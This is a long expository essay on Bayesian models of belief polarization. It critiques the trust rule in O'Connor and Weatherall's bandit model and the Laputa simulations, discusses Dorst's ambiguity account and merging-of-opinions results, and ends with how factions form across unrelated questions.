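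O'Connor and Weatherall had to add anti-updating to their model as a separate assumption, but here it follows from Bayes' rule. Merdes and colleagues still find it troubling that an agent's prior beliefs can decide whether a report counts for or against a hypothesis. They also point out a practical reason to assume that no source is systematically wrong. If few sources are, a listener who makes this assumption avoids mistaking honest sources for liars and may end up with more accurate beliefs.

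The Lyme-literate doctors suspect industry influence, but suspicion of bias seldom justifies this kind of reversal. If a researcher would reach the same conclusion whatever the data showed, that conclusion is not evidence either way, and a listener should ignore it. Treating it as evidence for persistent infection would make sense only if the listener believed that the researcher is more likely to reject persistent infection if it exists than if it doesn't.

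### The Laputa model

The best-known simulations with systematically unreliable sources use Laputa, a program by the philosophers Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson at Lund University, which Olsson describes in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013). The agents want to know whether a single claim, p, is true. At each step, an agent may receive a result from its own inquiry, such as an experiment or an outside expert, and may also hear from other agents. Every message is either "p" or "not-p", and an agent sends one only if its credence has reached a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, it sends "p" at a credence of 0.75 or more and "not-p" at 0.25 or less.

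Agents in Laputa share only their verdicts, whereas agents in the bandit model share their data. A verdict may rest partly on what the sender heard from others, including the listener.

A source's reliability is the probability that it sends the right message when it sends one. It can be anything from 0, for a source that is always wrong, to 1, for a source that is always right. Agents do not know how reliable their sources are, so each has a trust function for each source, which spreads its belief over all the possible values. The average of this function is the agent's expected trust, T. When an agent with credence C hears "p", its new credence is:

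T × C / (T × C + (1 − T) × (1 − C))

This amounts to multiplying the odds by T/(1 − T). The message has no effect if T is 0.5, and makes the agent less confident in p if T is lower. The agent also revises the trust function. It multiplies the weight on each possible reliability r by the probability that a source of that reliability would send the message, r × C + (1 − r) × (1 − C), and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. An agent that already leans towards p therefore shifts weight to the higher reliabilities when it hears "p".

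In *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, Vallinder and Olsson (2014) derived what these formulas imply for a listener who leans toward one side.

| | Message agrees with the listener | Message contradicts the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Source trusted (T above 0.5) | Belief strengthens, trust rises | Belief weakens, trust falls |
| T exactly 0.5 | Belief unchanged, trust rises | Belief unchanged, trust falls |
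| Source distrusted (T below 0.5) | Belief weakens, trust rises | Belief strengthens, trust falls |

Belief strengthens in two cases, and both can be self-reinforcing. When a trusted source agrees with the listener, the listener becomes more confident and trusts the source more, so the next such message has a larger effect. When a distrusted source disagrees, the listener also becomes more confident and trusts the source even less.

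The distrust can extend to an agent's own work. Olsson notes that an agent whose inquiries always give the right answer may still come to distrust them, if it began by thinking that p was unlikely and had no firm faith in its methods. When p is true, the agent then treats its correct results as evidence against p and grows ever more certain that p is false. This could not happen in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, where agents always trust their own data completely.

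### Splits in simulated groups

Olsson followed two agents in Laputa who both lean towards p and report honestly, but distrust each other, with an expected trust of 0.38. Neither inquires into p. Both begin by arguing for p, and each takes the other's argument as a reason to doubt p. The first agent stays confident enough to argue for p again, which persuades the second that p is false. When the second agent starts to argue against p, the first takes this as evidence for p. They end up nearly certain of opposite answers.

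Olsson found that the outcome in larger groups depended on whether trust matched honesty. If agents trusted each other and were honest, or distrusted each other and lied, the whole group became more confident of the view it already leaned towards. Groups typically split if honest agents distrusted each other or if liars trusted each other.

Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, tested how general such splits are. Each group had 50 members, who communicated and also did their own inquiries, which were right about 60 percent of the time on average. The study covered 285 kinds of group, combining five patterns of starting belief, from undecided to very polarized, with different levels of trust in oneself and in others. Olsson (2020) reports in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* that all 285 polarized to some degree, most of them as far as the measure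 allowed. Undecided groups divided into two equal camps, one certain that p was true and the other that it was false. If a group leaned towards p at the start, the camp that believed p was larger, but the other camp did not disappear.

Pallavicini and colleagues then looked for the cause by removing parts of the model. When they switched off trust updating, so that agents kept their initial opinion of every source, the groups still polarized, but more slowly. They had to collect these results by hand from individual runs, so the evidence is weaker than for the main simulations. The groups also polarized when agents could not repeat a message unless they had a new result from inquiry, and when the number of agents who could communicate was varied.

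They eventually blamed the agents' failure to treat disagreement as a sign that their own inquiries might be faulty. Olsson rejects this explanation because groups split even when nobody does any inquiry. He argues instead that groups split because agents judge a message by whether they expected it and allow that a source may be systematically wrong.

To isolate these causes, Olsson considered two people, John and Mary, who hear only one source, which says "p" at every step. Mary starts with a credence of 0.75 in p and John with 0.25. If Mary's expected trust in the source is 0.54 and John's is 0.46, their credences move apart after the first message. If both have an expected trust of 0.5, the first message changes neither credence, but they begin to diverge after the second. By the twentieth step, Mary is almost certain that p is true and John is almost certain that it is false.

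The second case is more surprising. John and Mary start with the same neutral view of the source and hear exactly the same messages, so Bayes' rule seems to have turned a disagreement about p into near-certainty on both sides.

### Does Bayes' rule drive John and Mary apart?

A simpler version of the case suggests that it does not. Suppose the source is either right 90 percent of the time or wrong 90 percent of the time. John and Mary think these equally likely, so expected trust is again 0.5. When the source first reports "p", Mary's credence stays at 0.75, but the chance she gives to the source being accurate rises from 50 to 70 percent.

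That 70 percent is an average over two cases. The chance that the source is the accurate kind is 90 percent if p is true, because its first message was then right, and 10 percent if p is false, because the message was then wrong. A Bayesian has to take this dependence into account when the next message arrives. The probability of a second "p" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if p is true, and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 if p is false. Since the second message is equally probable either way, Mary's credence in p should stay at 0.75.

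The same holds for any number of messages and for any trust function that is symmetric around 0.5, including the bell-shaped one that Olsson gave to John and Mary. Under such a function, the source is as likely to be reliable to a given degree as to be unreliable to that degree. A run of "p" messages therefore fits a true p and a reliable source as well as it fits a false p and an equally unreliable source. A Bayesian who updates on p and the source's reliability together will never change their credence in p, however often the source repeats the message.

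Laputa gives a different answer because its agents do not track their credence in p jointly with their beliefs about a source's reliability. The derivation that Pallavicini and colleagues set out in an appendix assumes that the two are independent. This is reasonable at the start, but it stops being true once the first message arrives. Laputa nevertheless updates the credence and the trust function separately, then applies the same formulas to the next message as if the two were independent again. Merdes and colleagues confirm that the model treats several reports from one source as independent, and say this is for computational reasons. Users of a rival model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have instead kept all the reports in a single calculation.

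In the simplified case, the difference between the two methods is large.

| Messages heard | Mary, full Bayesian | John, full Bayesian | Mary, Laputa's method | John, Laputa's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With Laputa's method, Mary counts her own opinion twice. She trusts the source only because it agreed with her existing leaning towards p, then becomes more confident in p because a source she trusts has asserted it. With Olsson's bell-shaped trust function, the effect is much smaller at first, raising her confidence from 0.75 to only about 0.757 on the second message, but it grows with further messages.

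Olsson has proposed reading each message as a new argument for p instead of a repetition of the sender's opinion. Vallinder and Olsson think this solves the problem of agents who grow more confident each time a source repeats itself. It does not solve the problem here, which is that Laputa keeps no record of why Mary trusts the source. The full Bayesian calculation already treats every message as new evidence from the source, so reading messages this way does not remove Laputa's error.

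John and Mary still diverge if they start with different views of the source. Under both methods, the first message takes Mary to about 0.78 and John to about 0.22. If they then keep track of p and the source together, they continue to move apart, though more slowly than in Laputa, and reach roughly 0.96 and 0.04 after twenty messages. Two people can therefore diverge by Bayes' rule alone, but in this example they must first disagree about whether the source is more likely to be right or wrong, and disagreeing about p is not enough.

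This weakens the claim that ideal Bayesians polarize almost everywhere, but it doesn't account for all of the simulated splits. When Pallavicini and colleagues switched off the updating of trust, the groups still polarized, although Mary's kind of double counting could not occur. Those agents distrusted different sources from the start, which is a legitimate reason to diverge. But they also departed from Bayes' rule in another way, because an agent who is unsure how reliable a source is should learn about its reliability from its messages, and these agents did not. So the 285 groups show what agents do when they follow Laputa's formulas, and full Bayesians in the same groups might have polarized less.

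Laputa also assumes that a source is as likely to say "p" when p is true as it is to say "not-p" when p is false. It therefore can't represent sources that favour one answer whatever the truth is, such as the industry-influenced researcher that the Lyme-literate doctors have in mind. An agent who suspects that a source is worse than chance can only treat what it says as evidence for the opposite.

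### Is it better to update trust or leave it fixed?

People seem to judge sources by what they say. In experiments by Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants lowered their trust in sources that made unexpected claims. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) tested whether this habit makes beliefs more accurate and whether it divides groups. They rebuilt Olsson's model and compared updating agents with fixed-trust agents. The updating agents started with an expected trust of about two thirds and revised it after every message, while the fixed-trust agents assumed throughout that every source was right 66 percent of the time.

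All agents began with a credence of 0.5, so any split had to develop during the simulation. In the main runs, groups of 30, 60 or 90 agents received occasional evidence from the world, which was right 55, 66 or 75 percent of the time. Agents who were confident enough could tell their neighbours on the network what they believed. Hahn and colleagues compared each agent with a "shadow", which received the same evidence but never communicated, to separate the effects of communication from those of evidence. They ran each combination 100 times for 50 steps.

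Agents who updated their trust in sources were about as accurate as agents who never tried to find out which sources were reliable. Better evidence from the world improved accuracy in every condition. Communication brought beliefs closer to the truth when that evidence was good, but could take them further from it when the evidence was poor.

The differences in polarization were much clearer. Hahn and colleagues counted a group as polarized if at least one agent had a credence above 0.999 and another had one below 0.001.

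| | No communication | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trust | No polarization | Some polarization |
| Updated trust | Some polarization | Most polarization |

Agents that updated their trust could polarize even without communicating, because they also updated their trust in evidence from the world. An agent that received several misleading results early could become confident of the wrong answer, then distrust the accurate results that followed. Agents with fixed trust never polarized when they didn't communicate.

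In this model, communication polarized even agents who trusted everyone equally. When an agent passes on a verdict, its neighbours count it as new evidence and may then pass their own verdicts back. A little misleading evidence can therefore convince a whole cluster of neighbours, who go on reassuring each other when contrary evidence arrives. Updating and communication together could also produce more polarization than the sum of their separate effects.

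Polarization became more common as networks grew. Hahn and colleagues attribute the increase to communication, because the fixed-trust shadows didn't show it. Without that comparison, the increase could have been due to chance alone, as in O'Connor and Weatherall's larger communities. A second measure, the widest gap between neighbouring credences in the group, showed the same pattern. It is more informative because it shows that the agents separated, although it doesn't show how large the camps were.

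These simulations share some of Laputa's weaknesses. The updating agents use the same formulas, so some of their extra polarization may come from the double counting that affected Mary. The simulations also stopped after 50 steps, so they do not show whether the splits would last, as the splits in O'Connor and Weatherall's model do.

Communication may also have a smaller effect among scientists who share their data. Agents in Laputa can't tell whether two neighbours who say "p" ran separate experiments or are both repeating a third person's opinion. In the bandit model, every agent knows where each result came from, and communities without distrust always reached a consensus. In *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, Angere and Olsson (2017) found that more communication made agents in Laputa less accurate on average, but that it could help if agents shared only what they were nearly certain of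 and did not repeat a claim without new evidence. They also report a trade-off between a group's accuracy and how polarized it becomes.

A group can become more accurate and more divided at the same time. In a typical set of runs that Olsson describes, the average credence in the true answer rose by 0.119 while polarization, on a scale from 0 to 0.5, rose by 0.257. Most of the agents who moved presumably moved towards the truth, but the minority who moved away from it ended up further from everyone else.

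## Are agents who end up divided in this way rational?

Lena's distrust of Ian is easy to understand, since most people take a report less seriously when they think its author is mistaken about the subject. Saying that her distrust is justified, meaning that she has a good reason for it, is a stronger claim, and saying that her beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires is stronger still. O'Connor and Weatherall defend the trust rule as a justifiable rule of thumb, but they do not claim that it is individually rational and hesitate to call it 'rational with a capital "R"'.

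Their defence is that scientists have to judge how reliable their colleagues are, and that it might even be irresponsible to accept evidence without considering its source. They also distinguish the rule from confirmation bias, in which people favour evidence that suits them. Lena discounts Ian's reports because they come from Ian, so she would discount his report of a run of failures with B even though it would support her own view.

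O'Connor and Weatherall illustrate this with an uncle who claims to have documents proving that a politician had 46 journalists killed. If he also believes that quartz in the ground improves people's auras, it is reasonable to take his documents less seriously. Similarly, a paediatrician who says that cow's milk contains no nutrition loses some credibility on other matters. These examples are convincing, but in both the distrust comes from a belief about a different subject. Lena doubts Ian's data on B because of what he thinks about B itself, which is harder to justify.

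### The order in which reports arrive

Under the trust rule, the same reports can lead an agent to different beliefs depending on the order in which they arrive. This is inconsistent with Bayes' rule, under which each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio and the product is the same in any order.

A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose doctors fully trust any colleague whose credence is less than 0.5 away from theirs and ignore everyone else. One doctor has a credence of 0.501 that B is better. Two of her colleagues are certain that it is, but B failed in nine of one colleague's ten patients and in all ten of the other's. If she hears about the nine failures first, her credence drops to 0.04, and she then ignores the other colleague. If she hears about the ten failures first, her credence drops to 0.02, and she ignores the colleague with nine. If she used Bayes' rule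 to update on both reports, her credence would fall to 0.0007 in either order.

O'Connor and Weatherall's rule is less abrupt. With m = 2, this doctor would give each report a weight of about 0.002, so neither would affect her much. But order can matter a lot under their rule too. Suppose three doctors all have a credence of 0.6. One of them hears that seven of ten patients recovered in one colleague's trial and three of ten in the other's. The two results cancel out, so a Bayesian would return to 0.6. Under the trust rule, if she hears the good result first, she believes it fully and rises to 0.88. Her credence is now 0.28 away from that of the colleague with the bad result, so she discounts that result, ends at 0.76 and keeps using B. If she hears the bad result first, she falls to 0.23, discounts the good one, ends at 0.32 and abandons B.

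Measuring all distances at the start of each round would solve the problem in this example, but not in one where she had moved away from a colleague in an earlier round. Every model that produces lasting splits in this way has the same problem. For a split to last, the sceptics must at some point stop listening to the believers, so whether a report counts depends on whether it arrives before that point.

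An agent can let trust depend on agreement without making this mistake, though. When a hospital kept telling Ian that B was worse, Bayes' rule first lowered his trust in the hospital and later restored it. A Bayesian uses a source's later reports to reconsider its earlier ones, so the order of the reports doesn't affect the conclusion. The order matters for Lena because she never reconsiders anything she has discounted.

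### Can one derive the trust rule from Bayes' rule?

O'Connor and Weatherall remark in a footnote that one can. Jill would need beliefs about how likely Ian is to report a result if he really got it, and how likely he is to report it if he did not. For any level of trust, one can work backwards to the ratio of these two probabilities. Under their main rule, it comes to:

ratio = 1 + (1 − d × m) / (d × m × P_i(E))

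When Ian first reports seven recoveries, Jill's d × m is 0.6 and her P_i(E) is 0.094, so the ratio is about 8. She behaves as if he were about eight times as likely to report this result when it happened as when it didn't. When he reports seven recoveries again, the ratio is about 2.4. If d × m reaches 1, the ratio is 1, and she treats his report as unconnected to what happened to his patients.

This makes each step Bayesian on its own, but it does not answer the objection about order. A Bayesian can change her mind about Ian, but only in the same calculation that changes her mind about B. Under the trust rule, Jill instead gets a new set of beliefs about Ian's reporting whenever the distance between her and Ian changes, whether or not anything she has heard supports those beliefs. One could suppose that she treats the order of the reports as evidence in itself, but it is hard to see what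 the three doctors could learn from it. Lena's position is even harder to defend, because she gives some weight to Ian's first report and then has to be certain that his later ones are worthless.

### Can people foresee their own polarization?

A standard Bayesian can't expect her own credence to move in a particular direction, because expecting to become more confident would already give her reason to be more confident. For example, the researcher with a credence of 0.66 that a new treatment is better is waiting for a result that will be either encouraging or disappointing. A disappointing result has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so she gives it a probability of 0.468 overall. It would lower her credence to 0.564. An encouraging result has probability 0.532 and would raise her credence to 0.744. The average of these two possible credences, weighted by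 the probabilities of the results, is exactly her current 0.66.

*Rational Polarization* (Dorst 2023) argues that most attempts to show that polarization is rational face a problem, because people can often predict how their own opinions will change. Alice and Bob, who trusted different hospitals, moved apart by following Bayes' rule. Somebody who knew what the hospitals were going to report could have predicted this, but Alice and Bob could not. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no opinion on whether there is a real distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on facts. Most students at Oxford thought there was and most at Harvard did not, so he could predict his future opinion from his choice of university, although the choice was no evidence about the question. A young doctor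 deciding whether to train with Lyme-literate physicians might be in a similar position.

Dorst places O'Connor and Weatherall's model among those that allow predictable polarization only if people update in ways that they should expect to make their beliefs less accurate. People in these models are also open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair to them but that together are certain to lose them money.

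The doctor with a credence of 0.6 shows how this can happen. Before she hears anything, she agrees with both colleagues and so trusts them both. She will therefore sell, for 60 pence, a bet that pays £1 if B is better and is cancelled unless the good report arrives first and the bad report second. If the reports arrive in that order, her credence is then 0.76, and she will buy the bet back for 76 pence, losing 16 pence whether or not B is better.

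### Dorst's account of rational polarization

Dorst thinks that predictable polarization can nevertheless be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person can reasonably be unsure how to respond to it. In the main example, Haley has a few seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks, such as P_A_ET, can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin toss determined whether she got a string with a solution. If she finds "planet", she knows that she should be certain there is a word. If she finds nothing, she doesn't know whether there is no word or she has missed an obvious one.

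Suppose that when the letters form a word, Haley finds it half the time. A standard Bayesian who finds nothing lowers her credence that there is a word from 1/2 to 1/3. In Dorst's model, Haley should also respond to subtle hints of a word, even though she can't be sure whether she has noticed any. If there is a word and she misses it, her rational credence is 2/3.

| What happens | Probability | Standard Bayesian's credence that there is a word | Credence in Dorst's model |
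|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Haley's credences are never less accurate than the standard Bayesian's, and they are more accurate when she misses a word. But she can expect her credence to rise from 0.50 to 0.58 on average. With many such puzzles, she can predict that she will become confident that more than half have solutions, though she doesn't believe now that they do.

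Dorst proves that ambiguity is essential here. If people are always certain what the rational response to their evidence is, they should expect an update to improve their accuracy if and only if they don't expect it to move their credence in a particular direction. If they are rationally unsure, they can expect an update to do both.

The same could happen in a scientific dispute if researchers recognize evidence for their own side more easily than evidence against it. A researcher who looks for flaws in an opponent's study gets clear evidence if they find one and ambiguous evidence if they don't. Westfall, in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, objects that this asymmetry is the opposite of what Dorst's model needs, because finding a flaw is clear evidence against the study, while finding none is only ambiguous evidence for it. However, a flaw in an opponent's study supports one's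 own view, so the asymmetry does seem to fit the model when people mostly examine their opponents' work.

Dorst's account therefore describes a plausible way for careful people to drift apart, but it doesn't show that Lena is rational. A result of seven recoveries in ten is unambiguous, and everyone in the bandit model knows what it would imply about B. Lena might reasonably be unsure how far to trust Ian, but the model replaces that uncertainty with a fixed formula.

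### Does enough shared evidence bring Bayesians together?

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that Bayesians who start with different beliefs will come to agree if they watch the same stream of data for ever. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* (2022) calls the idea that initial opinions "wash out" in this way an important pillar of Bayesian philosophy. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains that the theorem requires that neither person give probability zero to something the other considers possible. Then both can be certain that their forecasts of all the future data will become almost identical.

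People can agree about future data and still disagree about what explains it. If John and Mary listen to a source that keeps saying "p", both could become confident that it will go on saying "p". But if Mary initially thought the source was more likely to be right than wrong, and John thought the opposite, they would still disagree about p. This problem doesn't arise in the bandit model, because a better and a worse treatment have different long-run success rates.

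Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that the theorem guarantees little in practice, because people only ever have a finite amount of evidence, and a finite amount can move Bayesians' credences further apart. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.1 in some claim G and another has 0.9. Both think that a certain coin is fair and has nothing to do with G. Both therefore give a credence of 0.5 to the claim that either the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. Then they see the coin land heads. The combined claim is now true if and only if G is, so their credences in it become 0.1 and 0.9.

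In this example, the coin only transfers an existing disagreement to a new claim. Nielsen and Stewart also have a result about endless evidence, which weakens Blackwell and Dubins's condition slightly so that a person can give probability zero to some things the other thinks possible. Such a person must be certain that the two will either reach consensus or polarize, but need not be certain of consensus. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg 2025) identifies the kinds of public evidence that can make Bayesians diverge persistently on several issues at once.

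Neither kind of exception explains why Ian and Lena keep disagreeing. Both start with credences between 0 and 1, so neither rules out what the other believes. If Lena took Ian's reports at face value and he went on testing B, the theorem would apply and they would come to agree. She stays sceptical because she treats his reports as more uncertain than he does. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to some kinds of uncertain evidence that people update on by Jeffrey's rule, but finds that agreement can fail for other kinds.

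### Disagreement as evidence about one's own judgment

*A Sceptical Puzzle for Bayesians* (Roussos and Hattiangadi, 2022) argues that when two perfect Bayesians polarize over a claim, one of them must be moving away from the truth, and neither can tell from their own perspective which one it is. Knowing this gives each of them a reason to doubt their own beliefs. Philosophers call this kind of reason higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has judged one's other evidence.

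Agents who respond to a disagreement by lowering their trust only in the other person seem to ignore evidence that they may be wrong themselves. If two equally careful researchers disagree, at least one has probably made a mistake, and neither has an obvious reason to assume it was the other. Pallavicini and colleagues attributed the splits in Laputa to agents who never doubt their own inquiries when an equal disagrees. In *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, they argue that such agents are not irrational but meet only part of what rationality requires.

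Olsson had objected that groups split even without any inquiries. He expects that adding such doubt would make little difference in other groups too, because most of their information comes from other agents. He concedes that nobody can be sure without a precise rule, and Pallavicini and colleagues never wrote one down or simulated one.

Olsson's reply answers this proposal, but higher-order evidence could affect an agent in another way. According to the philosopher David Christensen, whom Nielsen and Stewart quote, a peer's disagreement is evidence "that one has made a mistake in interpreting the original evidence", and should lower one's confidence about the issue itself. An agent could lower its confidence for this reason whether or not it was making inquiries. Nobody has shown that Laputa's groups would still split if their members did so.

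The number of people who disagree with an agent should matter too. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, a lone sceptic among nineteen believers compares her beliefs with each of theirs separately and judges all nineteen unreliable. She never considers that she might be the unreliable one, though that is surely the more likely explanation if the nineteen reached their views at least partly independently.

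Not everyone accepts that disagreement should make people less confident. Nielsen and Stewart point out that two people can reason flawlessly from the same evidence and still disagree, so disagreement need not mean that anyone has made a mistake. Westfall argues that people who realize they have polarized need not always become less confident. But Roussos and Hattiangadi's worry remains even if nobody has reasoned badly, because one side is still moving away from the truth. The bandit model also leaves much less room for blameless disagreement, since all its agents agree on how probable each result would be if B were better or worse.

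### Judging colleagues on independent grounds

Christensen and other philosophers of disagreement hold that people should judge an opponent's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute. Otherwise, a person could dismiss every opponent simply for disagreeing, and no amount of opposition would count against their own view. The trust rule allows people to dismiss opponents in this way. The independence requirement does permit distrusting the uncle with the quartz about murdered journalists, because his beliefs about auras are unrelated to that subject.

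The full Bayesian calculation satisfies this requirement in how it weighs the hospital's verdict, and the trust rule doesn't. Ian used his opinion of B to lower his opinion of a hospital that disagreed with him, but how strongly the hospital's verdict counted against B depended only on what he had thought of the hospital beforehand. Lena had started with the same opinion of the hospital, so she multiplied her odds by the same number.

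To meet the requirement, the trust rule would need a different measure of distance. Lena might look at Ian's methods, his past accuracy or his beliefs about settled questions, instead of comparing their credences in B. Her trust in him would then not change as their opinions of B moved apart, unless she learned something new about him. In the formula that mixes her old credence with a full Bayesian update, a weight w would replace 1 − d × m.

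Suppose w is 0.2, the weight Lena gave Ian's first report in the original example. That report again takes her from 0.20 to 0.27. But now she keeps listening, and four more reports of seven recoveries in ten take her to 0.35, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.56. After the fifth report she is ready to try B herself, whereas under the original rule she would have stayed at 0.27 forever.

Any fixed weight above zero prevents a permanent split as long as somebody keeps testing B, just as a mistrust multiplier of 1 or less does. Fixing the weight can also keep the order of reports from affecting an agent's final credence. If the doctor with a credence of 0.6 keeps trusting both colleagues fully, their conflicting results bring her back to 0.6 in either order.

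O'Connor and Weatherall suggest a similar rule, though they admit it is harder to follow. Scientists could become wary of a source whose data persistently differ from most other sources' data. This rule would not make them wary of Ian, since his results would look much like those of anyone else who tested B.

Independent grounds do not guarantee agreement, however. Someone with good evidence that a colleague has falsified data may be right to ignore that colleague's results. In the Lyme dispute, suspicion of industry influence could be an independent reason for distrust if there is evidence for it beyond the researchers' conclusions. It can also be hard to tell which grounds are independent. The two sides disagree partly about how much doctors can learn from clinical experience, so a judgment about who is a competent Lyme researcher may already assume an answer to the dispute.

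### Rational individuals and irrational groups

A group may reason badly even if every member reasons well. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks examine the claim that individual and group rationality are independent, meaning that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals can form a rational one. They test this claim in a model, similar to the bandit model, where scientists repeatedly choose between several options and share their results. A scientist succeeds if her chance of choosing the best option approaches 1 over time.

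One of their examples is a scientist who usually chooses the option that has done best so far, but sometimes picks one at random in case she has missed something better. When she works alone, she does this with probability 1/n in round n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she never stops exploring and eventually finds the best option. She also explores less when she sees more of other people's experiments, which seems sensible. With one equally active colleague, the probability drops to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so she can expect to make fewer than two random choices, however long she works. If her colleague follows the same method, both may settle on an inferior option, although either of them would have found the best one alone.

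A group can also succeed even though its members are individually irrational. Suppose each scientist tries her favourite option with probability 1/n and otherwise chooses whatever has done best so far. Alone, she may never discover that another option is better. But if every option is somebody's favourite, each one gets a fair trial and the whole community learns which is best. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge caution about claims that real groups succeed in this way.

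Mayo-Wilson and colleagues find that the thesis is true by some standards of success and false by others. A group of scientists always succeeds if each member's method would succeed whatever methods the people around her used.

O'Connor and Weatherall present their model as a case in which what makes sense for an individual differs from what is good for the group. The model supports the claim that a habit each scientist can reasonably defend may leave many of them with false beliefs, but it is not a clear case of rational individuals forming an irrational group. The trust rule breaks Bayes' rule, and an agent working alone would also fail Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' standard, since one who starts out doubting B will never try it.

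Humility can also harm the group. Ian, Jill and Lena began with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If they had taken their disagreement as a sign that any of them might be wrong and had all adopted the average, about 0.37, none of them would have tried B, and they would never have found out that it was the better treatment.

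## Why do disagreements on separate questions line up into camps?

People who disagree about one factual question often disagree about others as well. In the United States, people who reject climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership poses little risk and that legalizing marijuana would be too dangerous for society. A libertarian outlook might explain the first two beliefs, since taking either risk seriously could justify limits on personal freedom, but it doesn't fit the third. Weatherall and O'Connor use this example in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, which extends their model to several questions.

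They call such groups factions, meaning that the members share the same beliefs on logically unrelated questions. They wanted to know whether factions could form among truth-seeking agents who have no ideology and simply trust those who agree with them.

### Trust based on several beliefs

Each agent now faces two unrelated bandit problems and has a separate credence for each. The distance between two agents is the straight-line distance between their pairs of credences:

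d = √((difference on the first question)² + (difference on the second question)²)

Agents use this distance in the same trust rule as before, for reports on both questions. How much Lena trusts Ian's data on treatment B therefore depends partly on his opinion about another question, such as whether a new vaccine is better than the old one.

Ian and Lena started with credences of 0.6 and 0.2 in B. If they agree about the vaccine, the distance between them is 0.4, as in the one-question model. If they are completely opposed on the vaccine, the distance is √(1² + 0.4²), or about 1.08.

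| Difference on the vaccine | Difference on B | Distance | Weight on Ian's report, m = 0.7 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.08 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With m = 2, a difference of 0.3 about the vaccine is enough to make Lena ignore Ian's data on B from the start. With m = 1, she would always give his data some weight in the one-question model, but here she ignores it if they are opposed on the vaccine.

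Christensen's independence requirement gives this kind of trust at most partial support. It allows Lena to judge Ian by his views on other subjects, but this works best with settled questions. The vaccine question is still open, so Lena may be the one who is wrong about it. In this model, the vaccine disagreement also adds to her distrust of Ian over B, whereas the requirement would have it replace that distrust.

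Agents who are opposed on both questions are √2 apart, the largest possible distance. If m is 1/√2 (about 0.71) or less, every agent has some influence on every other and no split can last. The limit was 1 in the one-question model, so it takes less distrust to divide people who compare more of their beliefs. With three questions, the largest distance is √3 and the limit falls to about 0.58.

This depends on every disagreement lowering trust in a colleague. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that agents could instead base their trust on the question where they agree most. Lena would then trust Ian fully about B if they agreed about the vaccine, and comparing more beliefs could only increase trust.

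### A community that is already split

In the simplest version, half of the agents are permanently certain that the first new option is better, and the other half that it is worse. The agents start with random credences on the second question, and the simulation tests whether the same two groups come to disagree on it too.

Agents from different camps are always at least 1 apart, while agents in the same camp differ only on the second question and are always less than 1 apart. Suppose that agents ignore reports they distrust rather than anti-updating on them. If m is between 0.71 and 1, members of a camp can always influence each other, so each camp eventually agrees within itself. Any lasting split on the second question must then match the split on the first question exactly.

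Chance determines which camp ends up with the false belief. A community of six with m = 1 has two camps of three, whose members learn only from others in their camp. Each camp has a one in eight chance of starting with nobody who favours the new option, and such a camp never tests that option. There is about a 22 percent chance that this happens to exactly one of the two camps. If all six trusted each other, they would fail to test the new option at the start only if all six doubted it, a 1.6 percent chance.

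When m is above 1, camps can also split. If m is high enough, the community breaks into four groups, one for each combination of answers.

### Measuring how far beliefs line up

Weatherall and O'Connor ran each combination of settings 1,024 times. At the end of each run, they gave every agent a 1 for a true belief and a 0 for a false one on each question, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if half the agents are right about both questions and the other half are wrong about both. It is −1 if half are right only about the first question and the other half only about the second. The community has formed two factions in either case, so they ignored the sign.

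Because the measure ignores the sign of the correlation, even unrelated beliefs will show some correlation by chance. If six agents split three against three at random on each of two questions, the average size of the correlation is 0.4. The simulations therefore need a baseline, which came from runs with the same settings in which agents judged reports about a question using only their disagreement on that question.

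The correlation was above this baseline whenever trust depended on both questions, whether the community was already split or formed both beliefs at once. In the second case, nothing divided the agents in advance, but they ended up listening to the same people on both questions, so their beliefs moved together. As m rose, they became practically certain to polarize on both.

The correlation was strongest at intermediate values of m and fell when the community broke into four camps. Weatherall and O'Connor still count these camps as factions, because the members of each share a set of beliefs and distrust everyone else. But if the four camps are equally large, someone's view of the vaccine doesn't help predict their view of B. So the model explains why disagreements line up only when distrust is strong enough to divide the community but too weak to split it into four. With three questions,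 the correlation was usually closer to the baseline, though it still differed greatly from it at some values of m.

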